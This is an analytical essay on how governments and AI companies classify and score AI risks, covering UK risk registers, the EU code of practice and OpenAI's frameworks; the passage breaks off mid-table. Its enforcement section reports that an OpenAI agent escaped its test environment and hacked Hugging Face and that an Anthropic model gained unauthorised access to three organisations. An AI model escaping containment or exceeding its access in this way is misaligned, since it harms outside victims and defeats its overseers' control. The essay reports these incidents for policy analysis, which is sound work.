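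A hiring process that fails the test is not necessarily illegal. An employer can defend it by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but may still lose if it refused an equally effective alternative that affected the group less. The rule is therefore closer to the lower boundary of HSE's tolerable region, where an organisation has to start justifying a risk, than to an absolute ban.

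The rule's practical force has also weakened. It is an enforcement guideline that has never bound the courts. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group. But the order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act, which has explicitly covered such claims in employment since 1991, so employers still have a reason to check their selection rates.

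### When both risks need the same money

Setting separate limits for catastrophic and everyday risks can postpone the comparison between them, but the comparison still has to be made. Suppose the ministry has $10 million and could spend it all either on laboratory security, to reduce the risk of a pandemic, or on repairing its own hiring software. Both risks exceed their limits. The pandemic is a million times too likely by the slope-1 limit, and the software has a ratio of 0.7 when the minimum is 0.8. These gaps have no common unit, so the ministry cannot use them to decide which project should come first.

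HSE can leave some of these choices to others. When it considers whether a railway should invest in safety, it leaves the government to decide whether the health service could make better use of the money. This is a sensible division of work for a regulator, but the government still has to make the comparison.

The better reply is often that an organisation can comply with a limit by stopping the activity. The ministry could switch off the hiring software, go back to human recruiters (if they meet the limit themselves) and spend the $10 million on laboratories. An AI company could delay a model until it had adequate safeguards. Stopping the activity does not work for every risk, since the ministry cannot switch off AI models that people around the world have already downloaded.

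Stopping one activity also does not settle how to divide staff among the rest. A company with 20 safety researchers has to decide how many will test whether its AI helps with dangerous viruses and how many will test its medical advice, even if both risks are within their limits. Koessler and colleagues argue that measuring different risks in the same units can make such allocations more consistent, but they acknowledge that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting limits.

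The company could combine the two methods by first assigning enough researchers to check every limit, then assigning the rest to whatever work would prevent the most harm. If it ranked all the work by expected deaths, virus testing might take all 20 researchers, leaving nobody to check whether the medical advice was still within its limit.

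## The UK government's separate registers for emergencies and long-term risks

An organisation can also avoid ranking different kinds of risk against each other by putting them in separate registers, as the UK government does at national level. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. Its Chronic Risks Analysis covers long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, even though some of the worst harms AI could cause would be emergencies. It also keeps a third register that covers only AI.

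### How chronic risks left the national register

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. That assessment used to include chronic risks such as modern slavery, whose harm builds up over time rather than coming from a single event. Earlier UK government guidance, now public through the Covid-19 Inquiry, told staff to describe each chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. An AI entry in this form might read "AI-enabled fraud doubles within two years". Staff could then estimate how likely that increase is and how much extra harm it would cause, much as they would for a flood.

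Scoring increases in harm solves part of the problem with entries such as overreliance on medical advice, because the number of users harmed is not almost certain to double. But the method works better for new harms than for old ones. A harm that kills 5,000 people every year has no increase to score, while one that grows from zero to 300 deaths does. Many AI harms are new, so the method would score their growth but stop scoring them once they levelled off.

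The government left chronic risks out of the classified assessment in 2022 and out of the public register in 2023. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, listed AI, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance among the other risks removed. The Cabinet Office explains in the 2023 register's *Risk assessment methodology* that emergencies may need an immediate government response, while chronic risks tend to need changes in strategy or policy.

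The same document still described some chronic risks without scoring them, and its figures suggest that one of these, antimicrobial resistance, would have ranked first if it had been scored. Antimicrobial resistance makes infections harder to treat and kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the UK. More than 1,000 deaths is enough for the register's top impact score of 5, and the deaths are practically certain to continue, which would mean a 5 for likelihood. No entry in the 2025 register scored 5 for both. A pandemic came close, with 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

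A single matrix would therefore have ranked antimicrobial resistance above a pandemic. The 2023 pandemic scenario had a probability of 5 to 25% over five years and a toll of up to 840,000 deaths. Using the maximum toll, that gives 42,000 to 210,000 expected deaths. Antimicrobial resistance would kill fewer people over the same period, about 38,000. Separate lists avoid this ranking error, but readers can't use them to compare the two risks.

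### Scoring emergencies in 2026

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported seven additions, including interference in the UK's democratic process. None of the seven is specifically about AI, and no published entry in the 2025 edition was either. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) presents AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for example by automating cyber attacks.

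For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact examples below come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
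| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales are logarithmic, but the top impact band has no upper limit. An attack that killed 1,100 people, the pandemic that killed 840,000 and human extinction would all get the same score for deaths.

#### Seven kinds of impact

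Departments assess impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences across these seven areas drive the impact score. The 2025 edition described the scores as "combined" but gave no formula.

A single dimension can greatly change a risk's impact rating. The government moved a failure of the water supply from the lowest impact band in 2025 to the highest in 2026, because further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services. An AI risk could move just as far after further study.

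None of the seven dimensions measures unfair treatment. Alongside the scores, departments collect written information about which vulnerable groups a scenario would hit hardest. If biased software denied benefits to thousands of eligible people, the scenario could still score for its cost or for disruption to government services. It could also score for public outrage, which counts as a behavioural impact, so the same injustice might score higher if more people were angry about it.

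#### Two years for attacks and five for accidents

The government estimates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. As a result, an attack and an accident that are equally likely in any one year get different scores. The table uses the ministry's 0.5% figure for a pandemic and the two median forecasts from biosecurity specialists, and assumes that the annual probability stays constant.

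| Annual probability | If malicious (two years) | If accidental (five years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6%, score 2 | 1.5%, score 3 |
| 0.5% | Just under 1%, score 2 | 2.5%, score 3 |
| 1.5% | 3.0%, score 3 | 7.3%, score 4 |

In all three cases, an epidemic someone started deliberately with AI's help would score one point lower for likelihood than an equally probable laboratory accident. An AI system that acted against its operators' wishes would be harder to classify. Officials assess malicious risks by weighing the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, so they would have to decide whether software could count as the attacker.

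As in the expert survey, a five-year limit could miss most of a slow harm, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on AI.

#### What the worst-case rule leaves out

Excluding extreme outcomes can affect a risk's score. For example, the 2025 register gave the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory 1 for likelihood and 2 for impact, although a leaked pathogen could in principle start a pandemic. Presumably the department considered that outcome too unlikely for this entry, or left it to the separate entry for pandemics.

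A department that wrote an entry for loss of control over AI could do the same. It might choose a scenario in which an AI system disrupts several companies for a week, and exclude human extinction as an extreme variation. The resulting plan would probably be more useful to emergency services, which is the purpose of the rule, but the score could leave out most of the expected harm.

The 2026 guide does not define "highly unlikely". The older guidance generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or a credible attacker and a vulnerable target. The ministry's 0.5% chance of extinction would easily have met the probability threshold, but a one-in-a-million chance would not. Staff could also set a risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it, a likely problem for any unprecedented AI catastrophe.

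Another rule in that guidance makes AI risks in particular less likely to be listed. To avoid including several scenarios with similar consequences, the government would set a risk aside if a more likely one had a similar impact, so a natural pandemic could displace an AI-assisted one. This makes sense for planning hospital beds, since patients need the same care whatever started the outbreak, but less sense for prevention, because restricting what AI models tell users does nothing to stop a virus that jumps from animals to people.

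### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The 2023 register left out chronic risks, and for nearly two years afterward the UK had no public assessment of them as a group. During that time the government was developing a new method, at first for an internal classified document. In July 2025 it published the results as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which it describes as its first bespoke assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The analysis lists 26 risks, from climate change to skills shortages, but has full entries for only 25 because officials were still reviewing the effects of end-to-end encryption.

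The government argues that probabilistic impact assessments work less well for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and enduring. Officials instead gathered evidence on each risk, held workshops about how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

The document also shows other organisations how to use these methods. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they interact. In the document's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and companies cannot hire enough skilled people to defend themselves. The group then follows one scenario for up to 20 years or more, thinks of possible responses and chooses the three most important.

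This ranks responses, but the analysis does not rank the 26 risks. Its method has no step for scoring them, and the AI entry gives neither a likelihood nor an overall level of impact. The analysis describes how AI might affect jobs, but a minister could not use it to judge whether AI deserves more attention than antimicrobial resistance.

The lack of scores is defensible, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability that AI will erode public trust over 20 years, and a score of 4 would look more precise than the evidence allows. But people can later check even a rough estimate against what happened, which is much harder to do with a statement that AI-enabled disinformation "could" increase mistrust.

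#### What the AI entry covers

The AI entry is four pages long and focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, privacy and copyright, fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material, cyber attacks and energy use. Automation could disrupt industries and reduce tax revenue. For the longer term, the government is unsure how many jobs AI will replace or create, and warns that an international arms race could make it harder to agree on controls.

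A diagram connects AI with seven other risks. Five are chronic, including fraud and the dominance of large technology companies. The two acute risks are cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the diagram, someone could use advanced AI to design a bioweapon.

The entry is broad, but it does not discuss AI systems escaping human control, people relying on chatbots for medical advice, or people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The emergency register records events, and the two chatbot harms are not events, so neither public document covers them.

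The government may also find it hard to keep the entry current. It reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would mean an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. Officials can revise the emergency register as often as needed, but the government has promised only one new edition of the chronic analysis before the end of the current Parliament.

### How AI can change the emergency scores

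The two documents are formally linked. Whenever the government updates the emergency register, the owner of each emergency listed must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it and make it worse. The owner of a cyber attack entry, for example, would have to consider whether AI lets less skilled criminals attack more targets.

This is a sensible way to include a technology that affects many different emergencies. It is also the part of the government's method closest to Kasirzadeh's idea that accumulating damage leaves society less able to withstand a shock. For example, if deepfakes had already destroyed trust in official warnings, a national power cut could do more harm, and the owner of the power cut entry would have a reason to raise its impact score.

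However, a large effect may not change any score. If AI doubled the probability of a cyber attack from 8% to 16%, the likelihood score would stay at 4. A rise from 4% to 8%, half as large in percentage points, would move it from 3 to 4.

AI's effects can also go unnoticed when they are spread across many entries. Suppose ten emergencies each have a 6% chance of happening and AI raises each chance to 12%. The expected number of emergencies doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, but every entry still scores 4 for likelihood, so the matrix would look the same even if each owner reported the change correctly. The published method has no step for adding up AI's contribution across the register, so it would be difficult to use the results to decide how much to spend on AI safety.

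### Where a sudden loss of control belongs

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it, and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. None of the seven risks added in July was a loss-of-control scenario.

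Some sudden AI catastrophes still fit existing entries, at least in part.

| Possible AI catastrophe | Closest published emergency risk |
|---|---|
| An attacker uses AI to make a biological weapon | Biological attack, or pandemic |
| An attacker uses AI to shut down the power grid | Cyber attack on infrastructure, or national power outage |
| A faulty AI update disables many services | Digital resilience failure, added in 2026 |
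| An AI system escapes human control and resists attempts to stop it | None |

The last of these would meet the government's definition of an acute risk as a discrete, time-bound event that requires a sudden emergency response. The government also acknowledged in the 2023 and 2025 registers that AI has both chronic and acute implications. The gap therefore comes from where officials have put AI, and the definitions don't require it.

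The best argument for leaving this scenario out is that the government plans for the common consequences of emergencies, whatever their cause. If an AI system cut off electricity and communications, existing plans for power cuts would still help. They would probably not be enough, because an AI system, unlike a storm, could react to the people repairing the damage. Responders might also need to know who could order a data centre to shut down, or how to coordinate if they could not trust their own computers.

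The government does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive risks, so the classified assessment could include an entry for loss of control over AI that the public cannot see. But local emergency planners and companies also use the public register, and those without access to the classified version would not know about such an entry.

A public entry for losing control of an AI system might rank high. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary that uses the British assessment as a benchmark, puts the chance of this happening within five years at 10 to 20%, which would score 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic. It cites the industry's haste and uncertainty about what would happen if companies built artificial general intelligence. These are reasons to worry, but they do not explain why the figure should be 10% rather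 than 1% or 50%. British officials would need to define the scenario before scoring it, since losing control of one system for an hour is far more likely than losing it permanently.

Treating AI only as a gradual challenge also fits poorly with the government's expectations. In March 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress with transformative effects on society and national security. Yet the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July on the same day as the new register, discussed AI under "longer term challenges", focusing on jobs, cyber attacks, deepfakes and social trust.

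### The government's unpublished AI risk register

The register that Jarvis mentioned belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In autumn 2023 it set up a team, the Central AI Risk Function, to identify and assess AI risks, and the team began the register that year. The register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The team also finds an owner for each risk elsewhere in government, while DSIT handles measures that cut across departments, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

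The government's AI risk register is its closest equivalent to a single list of catastrophic and everyday AI risks. In February 2024, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* announced a consultation to check that the register captured the full range of risks. The department wanted the register to be a "single source of truth" for regulators, government departments and outside groups, and to reveal risks that fell between regulators' responsibilities. The same document discusses AI risks under three headings (societal harms, misuse and autonomy), but states that its summary does not prioritise some risks over others.

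The department also promised to publish the register. When an MP asked in 2024 how many risks it contained, the minister gave no number but said that publication would begin from spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament). A new government took office that July. Asked in December about the previous government's plans, the minister Patrick Vallance said only that the government was considering how best to engage the wider public on AI risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

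The government does not appear to have published the register as promised. In a February 2026 answer, Jarvis described what the register covered but did not point to a published copy.

The government has published little about how the team scores the risks. In September 2024 another minister said, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that the register helped the government to track risks and reduce their "impact and likelihood". This suggests that officials assess both, but the government has not released the scales, the time horizon or any ranking. Outsiders cannot tell whether loss of control scores higher than discrimination in hiring, or whether their scores can be compared.

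The national AI register does not necessarily use the scales in the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which the UK government wrote for departments' own AI projects. The toolkit's lowest likelihood band covers everything below 5%, a range the National Risk Register splits into three bands. On the toolkit's scale, a 4% chance of catastrophe would therefore get the same likelihood rating as a 0.01% chance.

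According to the toolkit, the Central AI Risk Function is preparing common AI risk scenarios and mapping their causes so that departments can treat the causes directly. The government also encourages departments to send the team their own records of AI risks, which will help it choose where further work on causes and treatments would benefit departments most. This expected benefit is a better basis for allocating effort than the size of a risk alone. But departments mostly buy and run AI systems, so their records will probably contain many more problems with biased or unreliable software than with bioweapons or loss of control. If the team ranked risks by how often they appeared in these records, everyday risks would come first.

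## The EU code of practice and the dispute over which risks must be assessed

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so they may never list a harm that does not count as systemic. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed. The final text on systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, came out in July 2025. Two of the code's vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the papers on AI risk limits by Ziosi and colleagues and by Koessler and colleagues.

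The code makes companies assess four risks, all of which could be catastrophic. It lets companies decide whether discrimination and most other everyday harms are systemic risks. Rights groups and several politicians who negotiated the Act object that the law does not give companies this choice.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model as covered if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as the number of users.

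Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of the harm they do, or could foreseeably do, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products and companies that build on the model.

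Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives examples including chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, major accidents, disinformation, loss of privacy, and harmful bias and discrimination.

An AI-assisted pandemic easily fits the definition, but discrimination is harder to classify. The recital names it and the article covers fundamental rights, but much weaker models also discriminate, so a company could argue that the harm is not specific to the most advanced ones. Most of the dispute is about how to read that first condition of the definition.

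### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The experts published three drafts before the final text. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), about 1,000 stakeholders took part.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies may identify more |
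| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies commit to considering a list of "additional risks" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A list "for potential consideration", which now includes discrimination |
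| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies draw up their own list from five broad types of risk and decide which are systemic |

A separate tier of "additional risks" first appeared under that name in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It included privacy, child sexual abuse material, unreliable infrastructure, the environment and human agency. The first draft had only invited companies to look for further risks and given some examples.

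Critics call the corresponding list in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* optional, which is roughly right but simplifies the text. A company still had to select any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes a drafters' note that uses the word "optional", but that note was about risk tiers, the levels a company defines to decide how much risk it will accept. The critics have better support in another drafters' note, which refers to additional risks that companies "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

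The final text is firmer and requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they compile their lists, and to tell the Commission's AI Office how they did so. Companies can still conclude that none of these risks is systemic.

#### The four specified risks

The final text calls the compulsory entries "specified" risks. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear entry covers models that make attacks or accidents much easier to cause or much more harmful. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.

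Harmful manipulation is the closest of the code's four risks to an everyday harm, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify it differently. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that manipulated one customer into buying a subscription would not qualify, but one that did this to millions of people might.

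Overreliance on a chatbot's medical advice falls outside all four, because a chatbot can give bad advice without any strategy to mislead. A company would have to consider it under public health, where it might argue that better models make fewer mistakes. Deaths could still rise as the error rate fell, because better models may also lead more people to skip the doctor.

### How a company assesses and accepts a risk

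Under the code, a company about to release a new model automatically puts the four specified risks on its list. It then looks for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about similar models, past incidents and any information from the AI Office. It must draw on the examples the code names, which include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. The company examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk and keeps those it considers systemic. For every risk on the final list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

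In the next stage, analysis, the company gathers outside evidence, such as research papers and expert interviews, and tests the model. For a biological risk, it might compare how well people perform laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. It also maps the steps from the model to the harm, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and keeps monitoring the model after release.

The code allows almost any format for the estimate, including a label such as "moderate", a risk matrix or a probability distribution. Companies that choose a matrix can therefore run into the problems of range compression, and two companies' ratings may not mean the same thing. The drafters had proposed that all companies define their risk tiers on a comparable scale, but dropped this in March 2025 because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers in different ways.

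The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for test errors and failed safeguards. Each company chooses and justifies its own tolerance criteria, because the code does not set the limits. For the specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. As an example of an unacceptable tier for cyber offence, the third draft described a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts.

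| | Four specified risks | All other risks |
|---|---|---|
| How the risk gets on the list | Automatically | The company concludes that it is systemic |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | The same tiers, or other "appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the company uses tiers |
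| Condition for release | The company finds the risk acceptable | The same, once the risk is on the list |

It makes sense to allow criteria other than tiers, because bias is a tendency that a scale of increasing capability describes poorly. For discrimination in hiring, a company could use a limit like the US four-fifths rule. But the code's measurability requirement applies only to tiers, so a company could also adopt a vaguer standard that an outsider would struggle to check.

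If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. A company with both bioweapons and discrimination on its list would have to weigh one against the other, and the code gives no method for this.

#### What would trigger an assessment of discrimination

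Large-scale discrimination gets a full assessment only if the company concludes that it meets all three conditions in the Act's definition. Discrimination by a model that many employers use to screen job applicants would easily meet the last two, but the first can exclude even a very large harm.

Suppose employers use an older model that wrongly rejects 10,000 qualified women a year, and a new model would reject the same number. The new model's developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because the older model does as much harm. That argument would be much harder to make if the new model could infer from an applicant's writing style that she was a woman, and marked her down for it.

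A third possibility is less clear. The new model might be no more biased than the old one but so much more useful that ten times as many employers adopt it, and 100,000 women lose out. Advanced capabilities would then have caused the increase only by making the model more popular. The code lists dependence on reach as a characteristic that can contribute to a systemic risk, but it requires a link to advanced capabilities and does not specify whether popularity can provide that link.

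The test therefore works like the baselines in the debate over risk limits, where a company may count only the danger its own model adds. It screens risks by what is new about them before anyone compares their size. A frequent harm can fail the test because AI models have been causing it for years, which also makes it easy to document.

### The case that the code contradicts the Act

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected to the list from the first draft, which it said favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to rights (CDT, 2024), even though that draft still listed discrimination as a risk.

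CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters had added a requirement the Act does not contain. Once a model qualifies as one with systemic risk, each of its risks must also come from the capabilities that set it apart. CDT would look at the scale of the impact instead, because thousands of products may build on the same model and repeat its faults. It also notes that companies must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so it would be odd not to require them to assess the risk of such breaches beforehand.

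Eight of the Act's negotiators made a similar case to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention". They argued that the code's drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover with the list of risks those models pose.

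The letter is good evidence of what these negotiators wanted but weaker evidence of what the law requires. It quotes the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights and leaves out the opening condition, on which the drafters rely. Courts interpret the text the EU adopted, and other governments may have understood the compromise differently.

The negotiators' point about designation is stronger. The Commission can bring a model under the rules because of its impact, even if its training used too little computing power to qualify automatically. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the Commission designated R1 because many people used it, a strict reading of "specific to high-impact capabilities" could exclude the harms that come from its popularity.

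Recital 110 also supports the critics' argument, though less than they suggest. It shows that lawmakers thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, but recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that the recital comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international agreement on advanced AI, which may explain why the recital's examples fit the Act's definition so loosely.

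### The drafters' reasons

The drafters rely mainly on the definition of systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say that a risk is systemic chiefly because of its link to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote the code for only about 5 to 15 companies. They also asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the obligations only to risks specific to frontier capabilities, which suggests they did not think the question was settled.

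I think the wording supports the drafters in requiring some link to advanced capabilities.

It gives the drafters less support for concluding that discrimination has no such link. In December 2024, their stated considerations for choosing the compulsory risks included being specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination was still on the list. The definition did not change before March, so the drafters must have changed their judgement of discrimination or of how strictly to apply the test. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. A company looking for a link to advanced capabilities would have to take this research seriously, although it does not show that today's best models are worse than their predecessors.

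#### What a company can assess in a model

The December 2024 considerations also included whether a model's developer can meaningfully assess the risk. Discrimination often depends on the product a model is used in. One product might use a model to write poems while another uses the same model to reject job applicants, and the developer may not know about either.

This difficulty is real, but the specified risks share it. The danger from biological advice also depends on who asks and what laboratory they have. A company can test for bias by giving its model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, which is simpler than running a trial of laboratory skills. The drafters evidently thought discrimination could be assessed to some extent, since they put it on the same draft's compulsory list.

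The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compares general-purpose models to engines and argues that regulators should check the engine instead of every car that contains it. Regulators approve whole cars too, so the comparison better supports checks at both levels. An employer can measure how many women its hiring software rejects, but only the maker of the model can examine the training data or retrain the model. CDT adds that the third draft did not require companies to tell their business customers how they looked for bias.

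#### What other EU laws cover

The drafters also wrote in March 2025 that the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed" by other rules. CDT examined each law the drafters named.

| Law | What it covers | Gap identified by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for AI systems | Mainly products with high-risk uses | Many products fall outside, and a product's maker may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model |
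| General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data | Whether it applies to a particular model depends on the case |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | It does not reach companies that only make models |
| Digital Markets Act | Core services of designated "gatekeeper" companies | It does not require an assessment of risks to rights |

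These gaps matter more for some products than for others. The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, so its maker must manage the risk of discrimination. The employer must also obey employment law. The drafters can reasonably argue that someone is already responsible for this harm.

By contrast, suppose a general chatbot recommends a lower opening salary request to women than to equally qualified men. The product rules would mostly require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, and nobody would have to test its salary advice before release. Each woman sees only her own answer, so she is unlikely to discover the difference and complain. An assessment by the model's maker could catch this kind of diffuse harm.

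Overlap with other laws is also not enough reason to leave out a risk. Cyber attacks are already illegal, but the drafters still expect companies to test whether their models make them easier.

#### Making the code easier to sign

The drafters also wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety policies that many companies already used, according to *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and other groups. The groups reply that only one of those policies made a serious attempt to address human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.

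A voluntary code has to attract signatures, but companies' existing practices are poor evidence of what the law requires. The final text also states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If a court decided that large-scale discrimination was a systemic risk, a company that followed the code could still have broken the law by failing to assess that risk.

Companies that want a template can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of a fictional developer concerned with catastrophic risks, and warns that it may not fully meet the code's requirements. A company using it would still need its own process for finding risks outside the four.

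### The first enforcement steps

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first test of those powers. According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

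OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", Virkkunen said. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations within the month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

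The incidents involve two of the four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control, and make both look less theoretical than they did when critics attacked the early drafts. Hugging Face was one of those critics. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it objected to the choice of risks companies must assess and asked for a code that let them focus on more immediate concerns.

The rules may not apply to what happened. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Act, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

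In these first cases, the Commission acted after specific attacks on identifiable victims. A biased chatbot may never produce an incident of that kind, so the cases do not show that the Commission considers discrimination unimportant. The duty to report serious incidents could still bring a case of bias to the AI Office, but someone would first have to compare the answers given to many users and trace the bias to the model.

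## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify manipulation

AI companies keep their own lists of severe risks, in addition to the four risks that the EU's code of practice makes them assess. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its main list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added it to its own list that September.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. Persuasion was one of the risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The highest level of persuasion risk described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI (2025) still listed the category in a February 2025 progress update for the Paris AI summit.

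Two months later, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left out persuasion. The "tracked categories" are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "high" level in a tracked category, and also during development if the model reaches the "critical" level. Since April 2025, no degree of persuasive ability has triggered either requirement under this framework.

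OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes three other ways the company deals with persuasion. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, covers manipulation. OpenAI also restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). These measures can stop a customer who is running a propaganda campaign, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

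### Five tests for a tracked risk

Under OpenAI's second framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a tracked category only if it creates a risk that passes five tests. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each test, so the last two columns of this table are one reading of how the tests apply.

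| Test | Requirement | Mass manipulation | Emotional overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm | Passes: a campaign could set off ethnic violence or a run on the banks | Passes if dependence could contribute to thousands of suicides or breakdowns |
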